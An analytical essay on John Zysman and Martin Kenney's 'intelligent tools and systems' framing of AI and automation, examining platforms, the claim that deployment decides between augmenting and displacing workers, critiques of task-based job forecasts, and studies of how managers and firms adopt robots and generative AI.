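# John Zysman's "intelligent tools and systems" framing of automation and AI

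## What Zysman and Kenney mean by intelligent tools, systems and platforms

John Zysman, a political scientist, and Martin Kenney, a scholar of regional development, use "intelligent tools and systems" to mean the digital technologies now changing how people work: data analytics, artificial intelligence (AI), robots, sensors and, in several of their texts, online platforms such as Amazon and Uber. In their view, AI is one tool among several. Because firms combine these tools, understanding how AI will affect jobs requires studying the combination and how firms deploy it, as well as AI itself.

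Zysman is professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the profile *John Zysman* by ITIF, a Washington think tank, he joined the faculty in 1974 and co-founded the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE), a research group he has co-directed since it opened in 1982. Much of his earlier work compares European and Japanese industrial policy, which probably helps explain why he expects the same technology to have different results in different countries. Kenney teaches at the University of California, Davis, and has long worked with Zysman at BRIE.

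The phrase also appears in the name of a project, Work in an Era of Intelligent Tools and Systems (WITS), which Zysman convened at Berkeley with BRIE and CITRIS, a University of California institute for information technology research. The economist Laura Tyson, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, was its co-organizer, according to the Hamilton Project's *Advisory Council* page. WITS was running by late 2017, when Zysman and Kenney referred readers to its website in a journal article. In December 2018 CITRIS announced a new research program on the future of work, in collaboration with WITS and BRIE, and it soon named Zysman as the program's faculty director. These efforts mainly produced papers, which Kenney, Zysman and colleagues summarize in *Work in an Era of Intelligent Tools and Systems*, a note that draws on joint work with the German labour ministry. The note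 describes a taxonomy of the kinds of work that platforms create, and a planned library of cases in which firms prospered and workers became more valuable as AI was introduced.

### From computable services to intelligent tools

The idea began with services. In 2006 Zysman argued that a service activity changes fundamentally once someone can write it down as a formal process with clear rules, because a computer can then carry out some or all of it. He called this the algorithmic revolution. He distinguished it from the growth of the service sector, part of which is an accounting effect. For example, a window washer counts as a manufacturing worker if a carmaker employs him, but as a service worker if a contractor employs him for the same work.

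Wladawsky-Berger (2014) quotes a later paper in which Zysman explains that once a firm has codified a process, it can break the process into parts, recombine them, automate some of them and copy the result at will. One of Zysman's examples is care for frail people at home. Watching over someone used to require a person in the house all day. With sensors and a network, a carer somewhere else can respond when the data show a need, though this work requires different skills.

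Kenney and Zysman extended the argument to markets in *The Rise of the Platform Economy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology (2016). Algorithms that had run inside single firms moved to the cloud, which is computing power rented over the internet, and other people could then build entire markets on them. Enthusiasts called the result the "sharing economy" and critics called it the "gig economy". Kenney and Zysman chose "platform economy" as a more neutral term because, they argued, a label affects how people study and regulate what it names.

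Zysman and Kenney also wanted a term for automation that was free of the biases in existing language. In October 2016, in *The Next Phase in the Digital Revolution*, a report for a Finnish research institute, they used "computation-intensive automation", or CIAutomation, which they said included AI and machine learning but was not limited to them. A year later, in *Intelligent Tools and Digital Platforms* (2017), they had switched to "intelligent tools and systems". In the first footnote, they wrote that they were "intentionally steering away" from the phrase artificial intelligence because it carries connotations, sometimes existential fears, that can divert debate from the immediate questions.

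The broader term has some merit. A debate about whether machines will one day dominate humanity does little to help a works council assess the scheduling software that management wants to install next spring. The term also covers issues that discussions of AI tend to leave out, such as who holds the data.

But "tool" isn't a neutral word either, because a tool has a user who decides what it is for. *Beyond Hope and Despair* (Zysman, Kenney and Tyson, 2019) leaves open whether AI will subordinate humans or humans will deploy it like any other instrument. Calling AI a tool more or less assumes the second answer. The umbrella term also makes it easy to overlook differences between the technologies it covers, for instance that one may be improving much faster than the rest. And Zysman and Kenney did not keep up the avoidance for long. The 2019 paper is largely about platforms and AI, under those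 names, and by 2020 Zysman was co-writing a paper called *Governing AI*.

### Tools, and the systems they form

Zysman and Kenney define intelligent tools by listing examples and never give a test for what counts as one. Zysman and Kenney (2018), also titled *The Next Phase in the Digital Revolution*, lists big data analytics, AI, robotics and sensors. Zysman and colleagues add blockchain and platforms, and say the phrase refers to the whole toolbox, which keeps growing. The note with the German ministry has the longest list, from basic software to 3-D printers.

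Zysman and Kenney wrote in 2018 that a system forms when tools "coalesce" into something that appears to be nearly autonomous. An automated port can look as if it runs itself, but people chose what it should optimize and somebody is paying for it.

Zysman and Kenney start from what they call the commodity trap. As production spread across the world, many firms came to make nearly the same product and could compete only on price. One way out is to sell the product as part of a service. In an example Zysman and Kenney return to, a tire company can sell a trucking firm a fleet management service that lowers what the whole fleet spends on tires, and charge according to use. Aircraft engine makers can sell engines on similar terms.

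This takes several tools working together. Sensors record the condition of each tire, as in the cloud-based monitoring that Pirelli introduced in 2017. A network carries the readings to rented computers, where software works out which tires need attention, and a person or another program acts on the result. The sensors and the software are of little use without each other.

The change in the product changes the business. A company that sells tires earns more when they wear out quickly. If it sells the use of tires instead, it bears at least part of the cost of wear, so it has a reason to make them last and to monitor how the customer drives. The work changes too, although Zysman and Kenney say little about tire workers. Zysman and colleagues use the example of cranes, which some makers now sell as part of port management services, to argue that a firm needs different skills to compete once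 its business model changes. For tires, this would probably mean less haggling over unit prices, more people reading data, and mechanics who replace a tire when software indicates they should. The mechanic's job could get better or worse, depending on how the firm sets it up.

It also raises the new question of who owns the tire's readings. If the manufacturer does, it may learn more about the trucking firm's operations than the firm itself knows. Zysman and Kenney expect the balance of power among companies such as General Electric, Siemens and John Deere, and between them and smaller firms, to depend on how such questions are answered.

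### Platforms and the rules in their code

"Platform" has two meanings in these texts. In the strict sense, used by computer scientists, it is a stable set of shared techniques and interfaces on which a broad set of users can build what they want. Apple's and Google's phone operating systems qualify, since outside developers write apps for them. In the looser sense, a platform is any online arrangement through which people deal with one another, often by app. In 2016, Kenney and Zysman thought Uber met only the looser definition, because nobody could use it to set up their own pizza delivery fleet, for example. They still counted it as a platform, and admitted that no definition was precise enough to settle what belonged in the category.

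The looser sense is the one that matters for Kenney and Zysman's argument, because they are interested in who makes the rules. They borrow the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law." Software can make an act impossible, or make it the only option on the screen, whereas a person can still break a statute and risk the penalty. They cite the 2016 fight between Apple and the US Justice Department, where in their reading a warrant had no meaning unless someone changed the code to carry it out.

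Uber and Airbnb are examples of private rules meeting public ones. A taxi driver may not refuse a passenger because of race, and a hotel must obey land-use rules and may not discriminate among guests. Both companies launched before governments had settled whether the same duties bind an Uber driver, who is a contractor, or someone letting a spare room on Airbnb, and if so, whether the driver, the company or the state has to enforce them. By the time officials took up these questions, many people were already following the companies' rules.

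Sellers on Amazon are in a similar position. The company can change their fees, decide how prominently their goods appear, bring out a competing product and close their accounts, sometimes without notice. Kenney and colleagues call this a "Kafkaesque" environment for a business. They also estimate that 31 platform firms theoretically affect 70 percent of business establishments in the United States. That figure is best read as the share of businesses that platforms could affect, since it doesn't measure how much any of them has changed.

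The code-is-law argument can be pushed too far. Governments can still exert authority over platforms when they choose to, and the 2016 essay mentions communities that banned Uber and Lyft. But platforms have moved first, and Zysman and Kenney point out that neither users nor governments can easily inspect the platforms' rules.

In the best-known comparison in this body of work, Zysman and Nitzberg (2020) argue in *Governing AI* that attending to AI alone would be like attending only to "steam engines and the rules for steam engines" when factories first emerged. Mark Nitzberg directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, so he does not consider AI trivial. They reason that the machine learning of the time needed very large amounts of data, that platforms accumulated such data, and that AI in turn made the platforms' owners more powerful. A law about AI that ignored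 platforms would therefore miss much of what it was trying to govern. They even suggest that platforms are the most fundamental tool.

This seems right as advice to regulators in 2020, but it is shakier as a forecast. A steam engine supplied power, and people had to work out how to arrange a factory around it. The comparison holds as long as people still have to organize the work around AI. Software that could divide up a job, assign the parts and check the results would be doing some of what the factory did. Nitzberg and Zysman kept to their position in *Algorithms, data, and platforms* (2023), written after the release of ChatGPT. They argued that the challenges of governing AI should be seen in the context of a toolbox of algorithms, data and processing power, with platforms even more important.

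### Where the definition gives way

Zysman and Kenney are inconsistent about whether a platform is an intelligent tool. In 2017 they call it "one of these tools". A few months later, their February 2018 article opens by describing platforms as "entangled" with intelligent tools, which suggests two separate things, but its conclusion refers to "platforms and other intelligent tools", which counts platforms as intelligent tools. The most likely explanation is that "intelligent tools" replaced an older term when they reworked the 2016 report into the 2018 article. The report opens by describing platforms as entangled with computation-intensive automation, a term that had never included platforms, whereas "intelligent tools" did by 2017.

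Still, there is some reason for the slip. A company that buys a robot owns it and can switch it off. A shopkeeper who sells through Amazon is using it in a sense, but Amazon sets the rules and can remove the shopkeeper. A platform is a tool for its owner, but for nearly everyone else it is closer to a marketplace that someone else controls, so the terms "tool" and "user" describe it poorly.

It is also hard to say what the category leaves out. If it includes basic software, it includes the spreadsheets of the 1980s. Kenney and colleagues accept this, writing that intelligent tools have been shaping jobs for decades. Zysman and colleagues remark that every modern machine is already in some sense a robot. That leaves out machinery with no computing in it and little else. This breadth does no harm to the argument that combinations matter, but it weakens generalizations about the effects of intelligent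 tools, because a claim that has to be true of a spreadsheet, a warehouse robot and a language model can't be very informative about any one of them.

They do exclude artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think as well as a person in every domain. The 2019 paper puts it off until "tomorrow, if ever". Zysman and Nitzberg go further and make narrowness part of what "tool" means. They write that each of the decade's AI achievements "is still a tool—and thus, narrow AI", meaning a system that works in a well-specified domain and does poorly outside its training data.

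If being a tool implies being narrow, then an AI agent that plans and acts for hours, across many kinds of task, either isn't a tool or is much narrower than it looks. The 2018 vocabulary describes such an agent better. The agent combines a model, rented computing, access to data and permission to operate other software, and the whole appears to be nearly autonomous. This is almost word for word what Zysman and Kenney mean by a system, so their framing can include agents if they are classed as systems.

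A user gives the agent its goal and permissions, and to that extent it is an instrument like the port crane. But the agent then makes many of the intermediate choices about how to do the work, and Zysman and Kenney assumed that a manager, an engineer or a worker would make those choices.

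## The argument that deployment decides between augmentation and displacement

Choices by managers and engineers carry most of the weight in Zysman and Kenney's account of jobs. In their 2018 article, Zysman and Kenney argued that intelligent tools can augment workers or displace them, and that the outcome depends on deployment, meaning how, by whom and for what purpose an organization puts a tool to use. They didn't lay the argument out step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

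1. A new technology does not fix the form of organization in which people use it.
2. Firms choose that form.
3. Their choice turns on whether they see workers as assets to develop or as costs to contain.
4. If people believe that displacement is inevitable, they will invest in tools that displace workers, and the belief will come true.

Zysman and Kenney use cars to illustrate the claim about organization. A society that wants to cut carbon emissions can electrify its vehicles and generate the extra power from renewables. Or its carmakers can sell hybrids, as Toyota and Honda did, which improves batteries while drivers keep using the existing fuel system. They conclude that a technology does not "entirely" determine the organization around it. That is hard to dispute, but the technology could still determine much of that organization.

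Zysman and Kenney write most clearly about workers as assets or costs in their 2017 article. They expect firms that compete on skill to use the tools to develop skill, which they take to be an aim of Industrie 4.0, the German program for digital manufacturing. Where a region has lost its manufacturing advantage and has few skill-based firms with political influence, they expect employers to bring in robots with little concern for workers. So whether a firm sees workers as assets depends partly on how it makes money and which firms surround it. This makes the premise more believable, but it also means the choice between augmentation and displacement is less free.

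The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) support the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They suggest it could work because an organization that expects machines to match people at everything within a few years has little reason to pay for tools that help workers. They also think investment leans toward automation because of an ideology among AI researchers that treats building machines that exceed all human abilities as the highest goal. But they admit that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much investment goes to automation and how much to tools that help workers, and they rely on anecdotal evidence.

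In the summary of their 2018 article, Zysman and Kenney write that social and political choices determine the outcome only "in part". They never say how large a part, and later they make the stronger claim that outcomes are not inherent in the technology at all. They also concede that it is probably easier to identify uses that displace jobs than uses that augment workers. This is likely because people can observe an existing job and know its wage, but have to imagine what a worker could do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. If so, a manager with no particular view of workers will tend to find the displacing uses first, even if nobody has predicted displacement. Zysman and Kenney want public funding for research to find uses that augment workers.

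### The excavator, the typing pool and the good-jobs strategy

Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, introduced an excavator that calculates the correct angle of its digging blade to avoid digging too far. Relatively inexperienced operators can now do work that once required highly experienced ones. Zysman and Kenney present this as augmentation, but note that augmentation often involves contradictory elements.

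The machine lets a novice do more than before, but an expert who spent years learning to judge a cut can probably charge less for that skill, because a contractor can now buy it along with the machine. This could happen even if the contractor thinks highly of both workers.

Japan was short of skilled operators, so the excavator may well have filled vacancies there without displacing anyone. In a country with plenty of experienced operators, the same machine used in the same way could lower their pay. The difference would come from the labor market, not the contractor's attitude to workers.

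The second example is Microsoft Office, which let people with little knowledge of computing use increasingly powerful computers. Zysman and Kenney write that it also led firms to eliminate their pools of typists and of clerks who did simple calculations. In 2018 they added that Word and Excel contributed to a rise in the number of staff assistants and computer specialists. They argue that the user interface matters a lot because it affects who can use a tool and what skills the next generation of workers will need.

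Office doesn't fit the premise about assets and costs well, though. Typing pools seem to have disappeared from firms of every kind, presumably including some that valued their typists. Once managers could type and correct their own letters, there was little left for a pool to do. Employers could still choose whether to retrain the typists as assistants or let them go, which mattered a great deal to the typists, but they made that choice after the tool had changed the work.

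Zeynep Ton's research on retail fits the argument better. Zysman and Kenney cite Ton's 2014 book, *The Good Jobs Strategy*, to show that a retailer selling ordinary goods can make money by investing in its workers and organizing the work so that they develop their abilities. One would expect retail managers to treat labor as a cost, so this is good evidence that firms in the same trade can choose differently and survive. It doesn't show how many could do so. If good jobs are profitable, why don't more retailers offer them? Either many managers are making a mistake, as Zysman and Kenney would probably say, or the strategy is profitable only for certain firms.

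### Augmented workers can still lose their jobs

The premises also leave out demand for the product. Suppose a firm has ten workers who each make 10 units a day, and it sells all 100. It then buys a tool that doubles what each worker can make, so all ten are augmented. If customers want 200 units a day, no jobs are lost, but if they still want only 100, five workers can make them and the other five jobs are lost, even though every remaining worker is augmented.

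The number of workers a firm needs is the quantity it sells divided by output per worker. Employment therefore falls unless the quantity sold grows at least as fast as productivity. If output per worker doubles, labor is the firm's only cost, and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, the price halves, and the quantity sold has to double to keep everyone in work.

A firm that sees its workers as assets could shorten the working day or find something new for five of them to make. But it can't control how many units the public wants, and if a rival makes the same goods with half the staff, it may not be able to afford to keep everyone for long.

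The same problem arises with pay. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an electric cable stripper, which lets electricians work faster. If the price of installing cable falls faster than each electrician's output rises, electricians earn less than they did with hand tools.

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Zysman and Nitzberg (2024) are hopeful about employment. They expect AI to reduce the cost of products such as legal drafts and computer code, so that firms may offer more and perhaps employ more people. They cite European Central Bank research in which employment rose within firms that deployed new technologies. But a firm that adopts a tool early can grow by taking business from rivals that then shrink, so growth in the adopting firms doesn't show whether employment rises across a whole trade.

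Zysman and Kenney's own history also suggests that demand matters. They write that the mechanization of American farming went relatively smoothly because industry in the Midwest and California was growing fast enough to absorb the surplus workers. The smooth transition did not result from farmers' choices about how to deploy tractors.

### Which workers a tool augments

A tool's purpose does not always predict its effect on employment. Cash machines do work that tellers used to do, yet the economist James Bessen, whom Zysman and Kenney cite, found that the machines had little impact on overall employment at banks. Office software helped people write and calculate, but it also displaced typists.

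Goldfarb, Gans and Agrawal, economists at Toronto's Rotman School of Management, turn this into a general objection in *Automation versus augmentation* (2024). They argue that a tool built to automate can augment most workers, provided that it automates a rare and well-paid skill. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, which hurt the drivers, but maps and dispatch by app together let almost anyone with a car do similar work. In medicine, they suggest, diagnostic software could reduce the value of many of America's 760,000 physicians and surgeons, but could also open better careers to three million registered nurses if nurses were able to work with its diagnoses.

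They also argue that augmentation can widen inequality. Office computing gave people new abilities, and it widened inequality because the people best placed to use them were already well educated and well paid.

The objection depends on whether people with ordinary skills can take up the work that remains. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that automating part of a job can lower wages in a model where all the workers are specialists. Deployment often decides whether others can step in. Nurses, for example, can act on what the software finds only if the hospital and the law allow it. The objection is therefore a stronger case against the terms "augmentation" and "displacement" than against the claim that deployment matters, because nobody can say which of the two a tool causes without specifying which workers they mean.

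Acemoglu and colleagues try to build this into a definition. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This is stricter than augmentation in Zysman and Kenney's sense, because the tool must make workers' knowledge more valuable as well as help them do more. They sort technologies into five types, only one of which meets the definition without qualification.

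| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Could go up or down | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could go up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Goes down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | A blood oximeter, which lets a technician take a reading that once took several specialists | Goes up for newcomers, may go down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
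| New task-creating | Fiber-optic cabling, which electricians have to learn to install | Goes up | Yes |

Komatsu's excavator and ride-hailing are both fairly pure cases of expertise-leveling, but the two groups of economists judge ride-hailing differently. Goldfarb and colleagues stress the millions of people who gained a way to earn money. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge those gains but decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, because drivers' earnings fell relative to the average as the number of drivers grew.

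They also offer some support for the premise that technology doesn't determine how work is organized. A start-up developed Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for custodial workers, with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It reads work orders, tells a worker which product will remove a grease stain, and checks the result by camera. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the underlying technology is much the same and that the difference lies in what each employer intends. They say they can't predict whether employers will end up using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

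Joshua Gans, one of the Toronto economists, replied to the definition with some irritation in *wtf is pro worker ai*. He calls it paradoxical because scarcity gives expertise its price, and expanding what workers can do makes expertise less scarce. He points out that education also levels expertise, yet nobody calls universal literacy bad for workers on the grounds that the few who could already read lost their premium.

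The paradox isn't quite a contradiction, since new kinds of work can expand abilities and reward them at the same time, but only temporarily. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tutor that retrains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no incumbents to undercut. They concede that a later version would bring in competitors for the people it had trained, but say that this worries them less. It is hard to see why, if competition from newcomers is the reason the excavator is off the list. Gans also doubts that anyone can judge such effects in advance, which is a problem for Zysman and Kenney too, who want firms and governments to favor augmenting tools before their effects are known.

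### Forecasting from tasks

Zysman and Nitzberg argue that if deployment decides the outcome, a forecast that looks only at what machines can do should go wrong. Their target is task-based analysis, in which a researcher lists the tasks in existing jobs and judges which of them a technology could perform. Their example of the analyses that led people to fear for work in general is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computerization.

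Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They labeled an occupation automatable only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, given enough data and the best equipment of the day. They then used those labels to train a statistical model on nine measures of things that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerization.

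The 47 percent is therefore a share of jobs. In 2017 Zysman and Kenney wrongly reported it as a share of "all tasks" and complained that others had been too quick to extend it from tasks to jobs. Frey and Osborne had been estimating jobs from the start. Many readers did move too quickly from jobs that machines could do to jobs that machines will do. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, protested that their figure "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would be lost, or when.

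The most important of Zysman and Nitzberg's four complaints about studies of this kind is that an analyst who begins with tasks can't see the decisions that will change them. A firm first decides what to sell, which market to sell it in and how to produce it, and the tasks follow from those decisions. Frey and Osborne did allow for some reorganization, but only toward what machines can handle. They note that a warehouse robot company got around its robots' poor vision by putting bar-code stickers on the floor, and in 2018 they argued that firms would simplify tasks to suit the new technology, much as farms with different soils all ended up with tractors.

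Another complaint is that such studies leave out the cost of introducing the tools, so they can't show whether a firm would want them. This is correct, and Osborne and Frey more or less agree, since they claim only to measure technical capability. But they treat the 2016 opening of a restaurant chain without waiters as proof that their model was right about waiters. One chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but not that most restaurants would find it worthwhile.

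Zysman and Nitzberg also object that organizations bundle tasks into jobs very differently, and that automating a few tasks may improve a job or make the worker more productive. Later studies of individual workers rather than whole occupations estimated that far fewer jobs were at risk, 9 percent in one and 14 percent in another. Osborne and Frey doubt that the difference in approach explains the lower estimates, because one truck driver's work is much like another's. They are probably right about truck drivers, but it seems less safe to assume the same of office managers.

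The last objection to the 47 percent estimate is that many of today's jobs didn't exist a few decades ago. The evidence for this is strong. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that nobody had in 1940. This is a reason not to use the 47 percent as a forecast of unemployment, but "The Future of Employment" never presented it as one. Farming employed over 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. Someone in 1900 could have correctly called those jobs exposed without knowing anything about the jobs that would replace them.

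Newer models address part of the critique. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a sequence of steps, which a firm groups into tasks and then into jobs. Narrow jobs let workers specialize, but time is lost at each handoff between them. A worker can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let the AI pass its output straight to its own next step. They call a run of steps linked this way a chain.

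For example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps as one chain, with the data scientist checking only the report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking takes 20 minutes however long the chain is, that the AI gets each step right nine times in ten, and that the data scientist reruns the whole chain after a failure. Fetching the data by hand takes 15 minutes. If the AI did only that step, checking would take about 22 minutes on average, so the person should do it. But if the AI is already doing the analysis and the report, adding the data step lowers the chain's chance of success from 81 to 73 percent, which adds less than three minutes of checking on average. The firm should then give the step to the AI, even though the person would be the better choice for that step alone.

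A small improvement in AI may therefore change nothing until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and the firm redesigns several jobs at once. To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined official lists of occupational tasks with data on how people use Anthropic's AI models. They found that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent. When suitable steps are scattered through an occupation, people give fewer of them to AI, even if the share of suitable steps is the same. The same kind of step is also more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI does the neighboring steps. These results fit the theory, but they depend on how accurately a language model ordered the steps in each occupation.

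This model deals fairly well with the complaints about bundling and, at least for labor, about cost. It doesn't deal with new kinds of work, because Demirer and colleagues take the list of steps as given. It also poses a difficulty for Zysman and Kenney. Firms in the model reorganize work extensively, as the deployment argument says they do, but only to minimize costs, and it makes no difference whether a manager thinks of workers as assets. The premise that managers' views of workers matter adds something only if firms with the same tools and costs would organize work differently because their managers think differently.

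## Who decides how the tools are used, and how those decisions might be changed

In their 2024 paper on generative AI, Zysman and Nitzberg argue that forecasts should start with how firms try to gain an advantage over competitors. An analyst would first ask which industries the technology exposes to new competition, then what problems firms in those industries face and in what setting, and then who makes the choices. The analyst would consider jobs and tasks last, because they result from those choices.

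A law firm could use AI drafts to win clients who couldn't afford a lawyer before, or to employ fewer junior lawyers. Zysman and Nitzberg name professional services, materials and pharmaceuticals as exposed industries, and would use surveys and case studies to test guesses about each. They would also study the advice that consulting firms sell, because they expect it to be formulaic and to narrow what clients try.

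Their claim that it matters who decides how the tools are used rests largely on two studies, one of robots in car-parts plants and one of chief executives with business degrees.

### Robots in car-parts plants

*Complements or Substitutes?*, a 2019 conference presentation by Helper, Martins and Seamans, describes two styles of management among American car-parts suppliers. (Zysman and Nitzberg misdate it to 2004.) "Taylorist" managers, named after the engineer Frederick Taylor, separate planning from manual work. They see robots as ideal workers because robots are reliable and don't complain or tire. "Pragmatist" managers believe the person closest to production knows things nobody else does, so they simplify a process before automating it and expect workers to keep improving it.

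*Who Profits from Industry 4.0?*, a companion paper by Helper, Martins and Seamans, gives an example of what such workers know. A camera system at a large carmaker sometimes rejected good products because the factory had huge skylights, and on cloudy days, with the sun at a certain angle, the cameras couldn't see well. Someone at another site with only the camera data would have struggled to work this out.

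For the 2019 presentation, the three researchers made about three dozen site visits and collected surveys from 119 plants. They scored each plant from 0 to 4 on how much production workers took part in solving problems and interpreting data, for instance by diagnosing faults or changing the programs on computerized machines. Plants with higher scores were not significantly more or less likely to have robots. Among about 60 plants that reported on the results of their robots, each extra point was associated with a 7 to 9 percentage point higher chance of reporting better quality.

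Zysman and Nitzberg report that Taylorist firms tend to substitute robots for shop-floor workers and that pragmatist firms use robots to complement them. The survey supports this only weakly. It didn't measure how many workers the robots replaced. The closest measure was whether robots had cut labor costs, which had no significant relationship with the pragmatism score. But the survey was too small to rule out a real difference. The data are compatible with each extra point on the pragmatism score doing anything from lowering the chance of a labor-cost saving by 15 percentage points to raising it by 8.

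Zysman and Nitzberg also associate Taylorism with integrators, the outside specialists who plan and install robots for manufacturers, but the correlation between using an integrator and the pragmatism score was only -0.1. Zysman and Nitzberg add that firms with integrators invest less in analyzing their own data. Helper and colleagues found that firms using integrators were more likely to keep data in-house and had hired more process engineers, though they warned that an integrator could capture the value of a client's data.

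### Chief executives with business degrees

The second study is much stronger, but it is about pay. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) followed 1,300 publicly listed firms in the United States and 2,366 firms in Denmark that appointed a chief executive with a business degree for the first time. It compared them with firms whose chief executives never had such a degree. The paper is a revision of a 2022 working paper that Zysman and Nitzberg date to 2023.

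Five years after the appointment, earnings per worker in the American firms were about 6 percent lower than expected from the comparison, and labor's share of the income the firms generated was 5 percentage points lower. In Denmark the differences were about 3 percent and 3 percentage points. Workers typically got smaller raises rather than pay cuts.

The two groups of firms were on similar paths before the appointments, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because firms in trouble hired business graduates when they already planned to cut costs. The results were also similar when the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died, and when Acemoglu and his co-authors used the fact that American boards with more business graduates are more likely to appoint one as chief executive.

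They then looked at what happened to wages when foreign demand for a Danish firm's products rose. Under chief executives without business degrees, a 10 percent rise in value added per worker went with a 1.7 percent rise in wages, but under those with business degrees, wages didn't rise. This is good evidence that managers in similar positions treat workers differently, and it fits the idea that some managers see workers mainly as a cost.

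Zysman and Nitzberg cite a study of managers with business degrees, along with the one on car parts, for the claim that strategies from MBA-trained managers and standard consultancies depend more heavily on displacing workers. The study found that employment and investment did not change after a business graduate took over, and in Denmark neither did robot purchases. If business graduates were displacing workers on a large scale, employment should have fallen. They might still use the same robots differently, but the study did not measure how robots were used, so it is not evidence that they do.

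### Japan, Germany and the United States

Zysman and Nitzberg also compare how firms in different countries adopted computer-controlled metal-cutting tools. Japanese firms grouped several simple machines into flexible cells that depended on workers' know-how. German firms favored complex machines that could do many tasks. American firms used standard machines, often to replace workers one for one.

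They attribute such differences to the conditions under which firms make decisions, including taxes, labor negotiations and the supply of skills. Their oldest example is the flood of cheap American grain into Europe in the late nineteenth century. Germany and France put up trade barriers, which in Germany helped the landed elite keep its position. The Danes instead fed the grain to cows and pigs and built a dairy industry.

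The machine-tool comparison is plausible, but Zysman and Nitzberg offer no figures for it, and national averages can hide differences between firms. Colombari, Geuna and colleagues surveyed car-industry firms in the United States and Italy and found both Taylorist and pragmatist firms in each country. Robot use did differ, with American firms more likely to consider robots an effective answer to a skills shortage. Counting robots wouldn't settle whether the comparison holds either. Krzywdzinski (2020) points out that many academics use robot density, the number of robots per worker, as their main measure of automation, but it can't show whether workers program the robots or lose their jobs to them.

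A better comparison might be between firms that operate in the same country but have owners from different countries. According to Helper and colleagues, US-owned firms in the American car industry have historically leaned toward Taylorism, while Japanese- and German-owned firms were more likely to be pragmatist. All of these firms operate under American law, so national setting can't fully explain the difference, and owners seem to bring their management habits with them.

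Germany is also where the hopeful version of the argument has met the most criticism. Zysman and Kenney thought the Industrie 4.0 program aimed to develop workers' skills. Pardi, Krzywdzinski and Luethje disagreed in a 2020 working paper for the International Labour Organization. According to Zysman and Nitzberg, the three argue that in the German car industry the idea of a fourth industrial revolution was a pretext for reorganizing work, often to workers' disadvantage.

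*Amazonization of industrial work*, a case study of a car assembly plant, describes new jobs moving parts around the plant, alongside assembly and machine operation. These jobs required few skills and little training. The researchers expected this kind of work to grow as cars became more customized, presumably because someone has to get the right part to the right car. A plant like this may keep or even add jobs while the work gets worse. One plant can't show how common this is, but it is a reason not to judge a deployment only by the number of jobs.

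### What companies have done with generative AI

Two studies from 2026 looked at how firms make these choices with generative AI. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), published in April, reports the findings of an MIT group that interviewed people at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, most of them large, established firms in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. The group also held meetings with representatives of more than 50 companies. Google's Digital Future Initiative helped fund the work.

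Armstrong and Shah found that employers used similar tools in different ways. In customer service, AI may draft a reply for an employee to check, or it may answer routine questions by itself. Some software engineers said they could now do a week's work in a fraction of the time. That might mean smaller teams, but other organizations planned to use the time saved to clear their backlog of projects. Armstrong and Shah conclude that it is up to employers whether AI makes jobs better.

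Their evidence shows that the technology leaves room for choice, but not that each employer could have chosen differently and done as well. Many of the people they interviewed were managers, who may see more freedom in these decisions, and more benefit to workers, than the workers do.

The study also fits poorly with the idea of starting with industries. Armstrong and Shah expected the uses of AI to differ by industry, but uses shared by many industries, such as software, customer service, human resources and law, were just as frequent as specialized ones. The companies mostly started from tasks. One large insurer collected more than 300 proposed uses in 2023 and put around thirty into operation. Zysman and Nitzberg could reply that these were early experiments and that the reorganization they have in mind comes later. For now, though, a list of tasks seems to be a fairly good guide to where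 companies try AI first.

*The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026), a June report for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that firms concentrate too much on saving labor and would do better to use AI for innovation and growth. Schatsky interviewed thirty executives, drawn from personal contacts, about 22 uses of generative AI that they believed had helped their business. In 91 percent of these uses, AI took over work people had been doing, while only 36 percent involved new products or capabilities.

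A company can save labor without cutting jobs. Aprio, an accounting firm, says AI frees about 20,000 hours every four months, and it plans to grow without adding people. That is good for current staff but less so for people hoping to be hired. The drug company Novo Nordisk used the time it saved on clinical documents to bring work back from outside agencies. Its own writers stayed busy, but the agencies lost business. Someone studying only Novo Nordisk would probably overlook that loss and count the change as a success for augmentation.

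The claim that innovation pays better rests on earlier research, chiefly a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues of around 2,000 companies. From 2010 to 2018, companies that invested more in AI also grew more in sales, employment and market value, apparently because they brought out new products. The interviews can't show that innovation pays better, since Schatsky asked only about uses that executives considered successful and didn't collect financial results.

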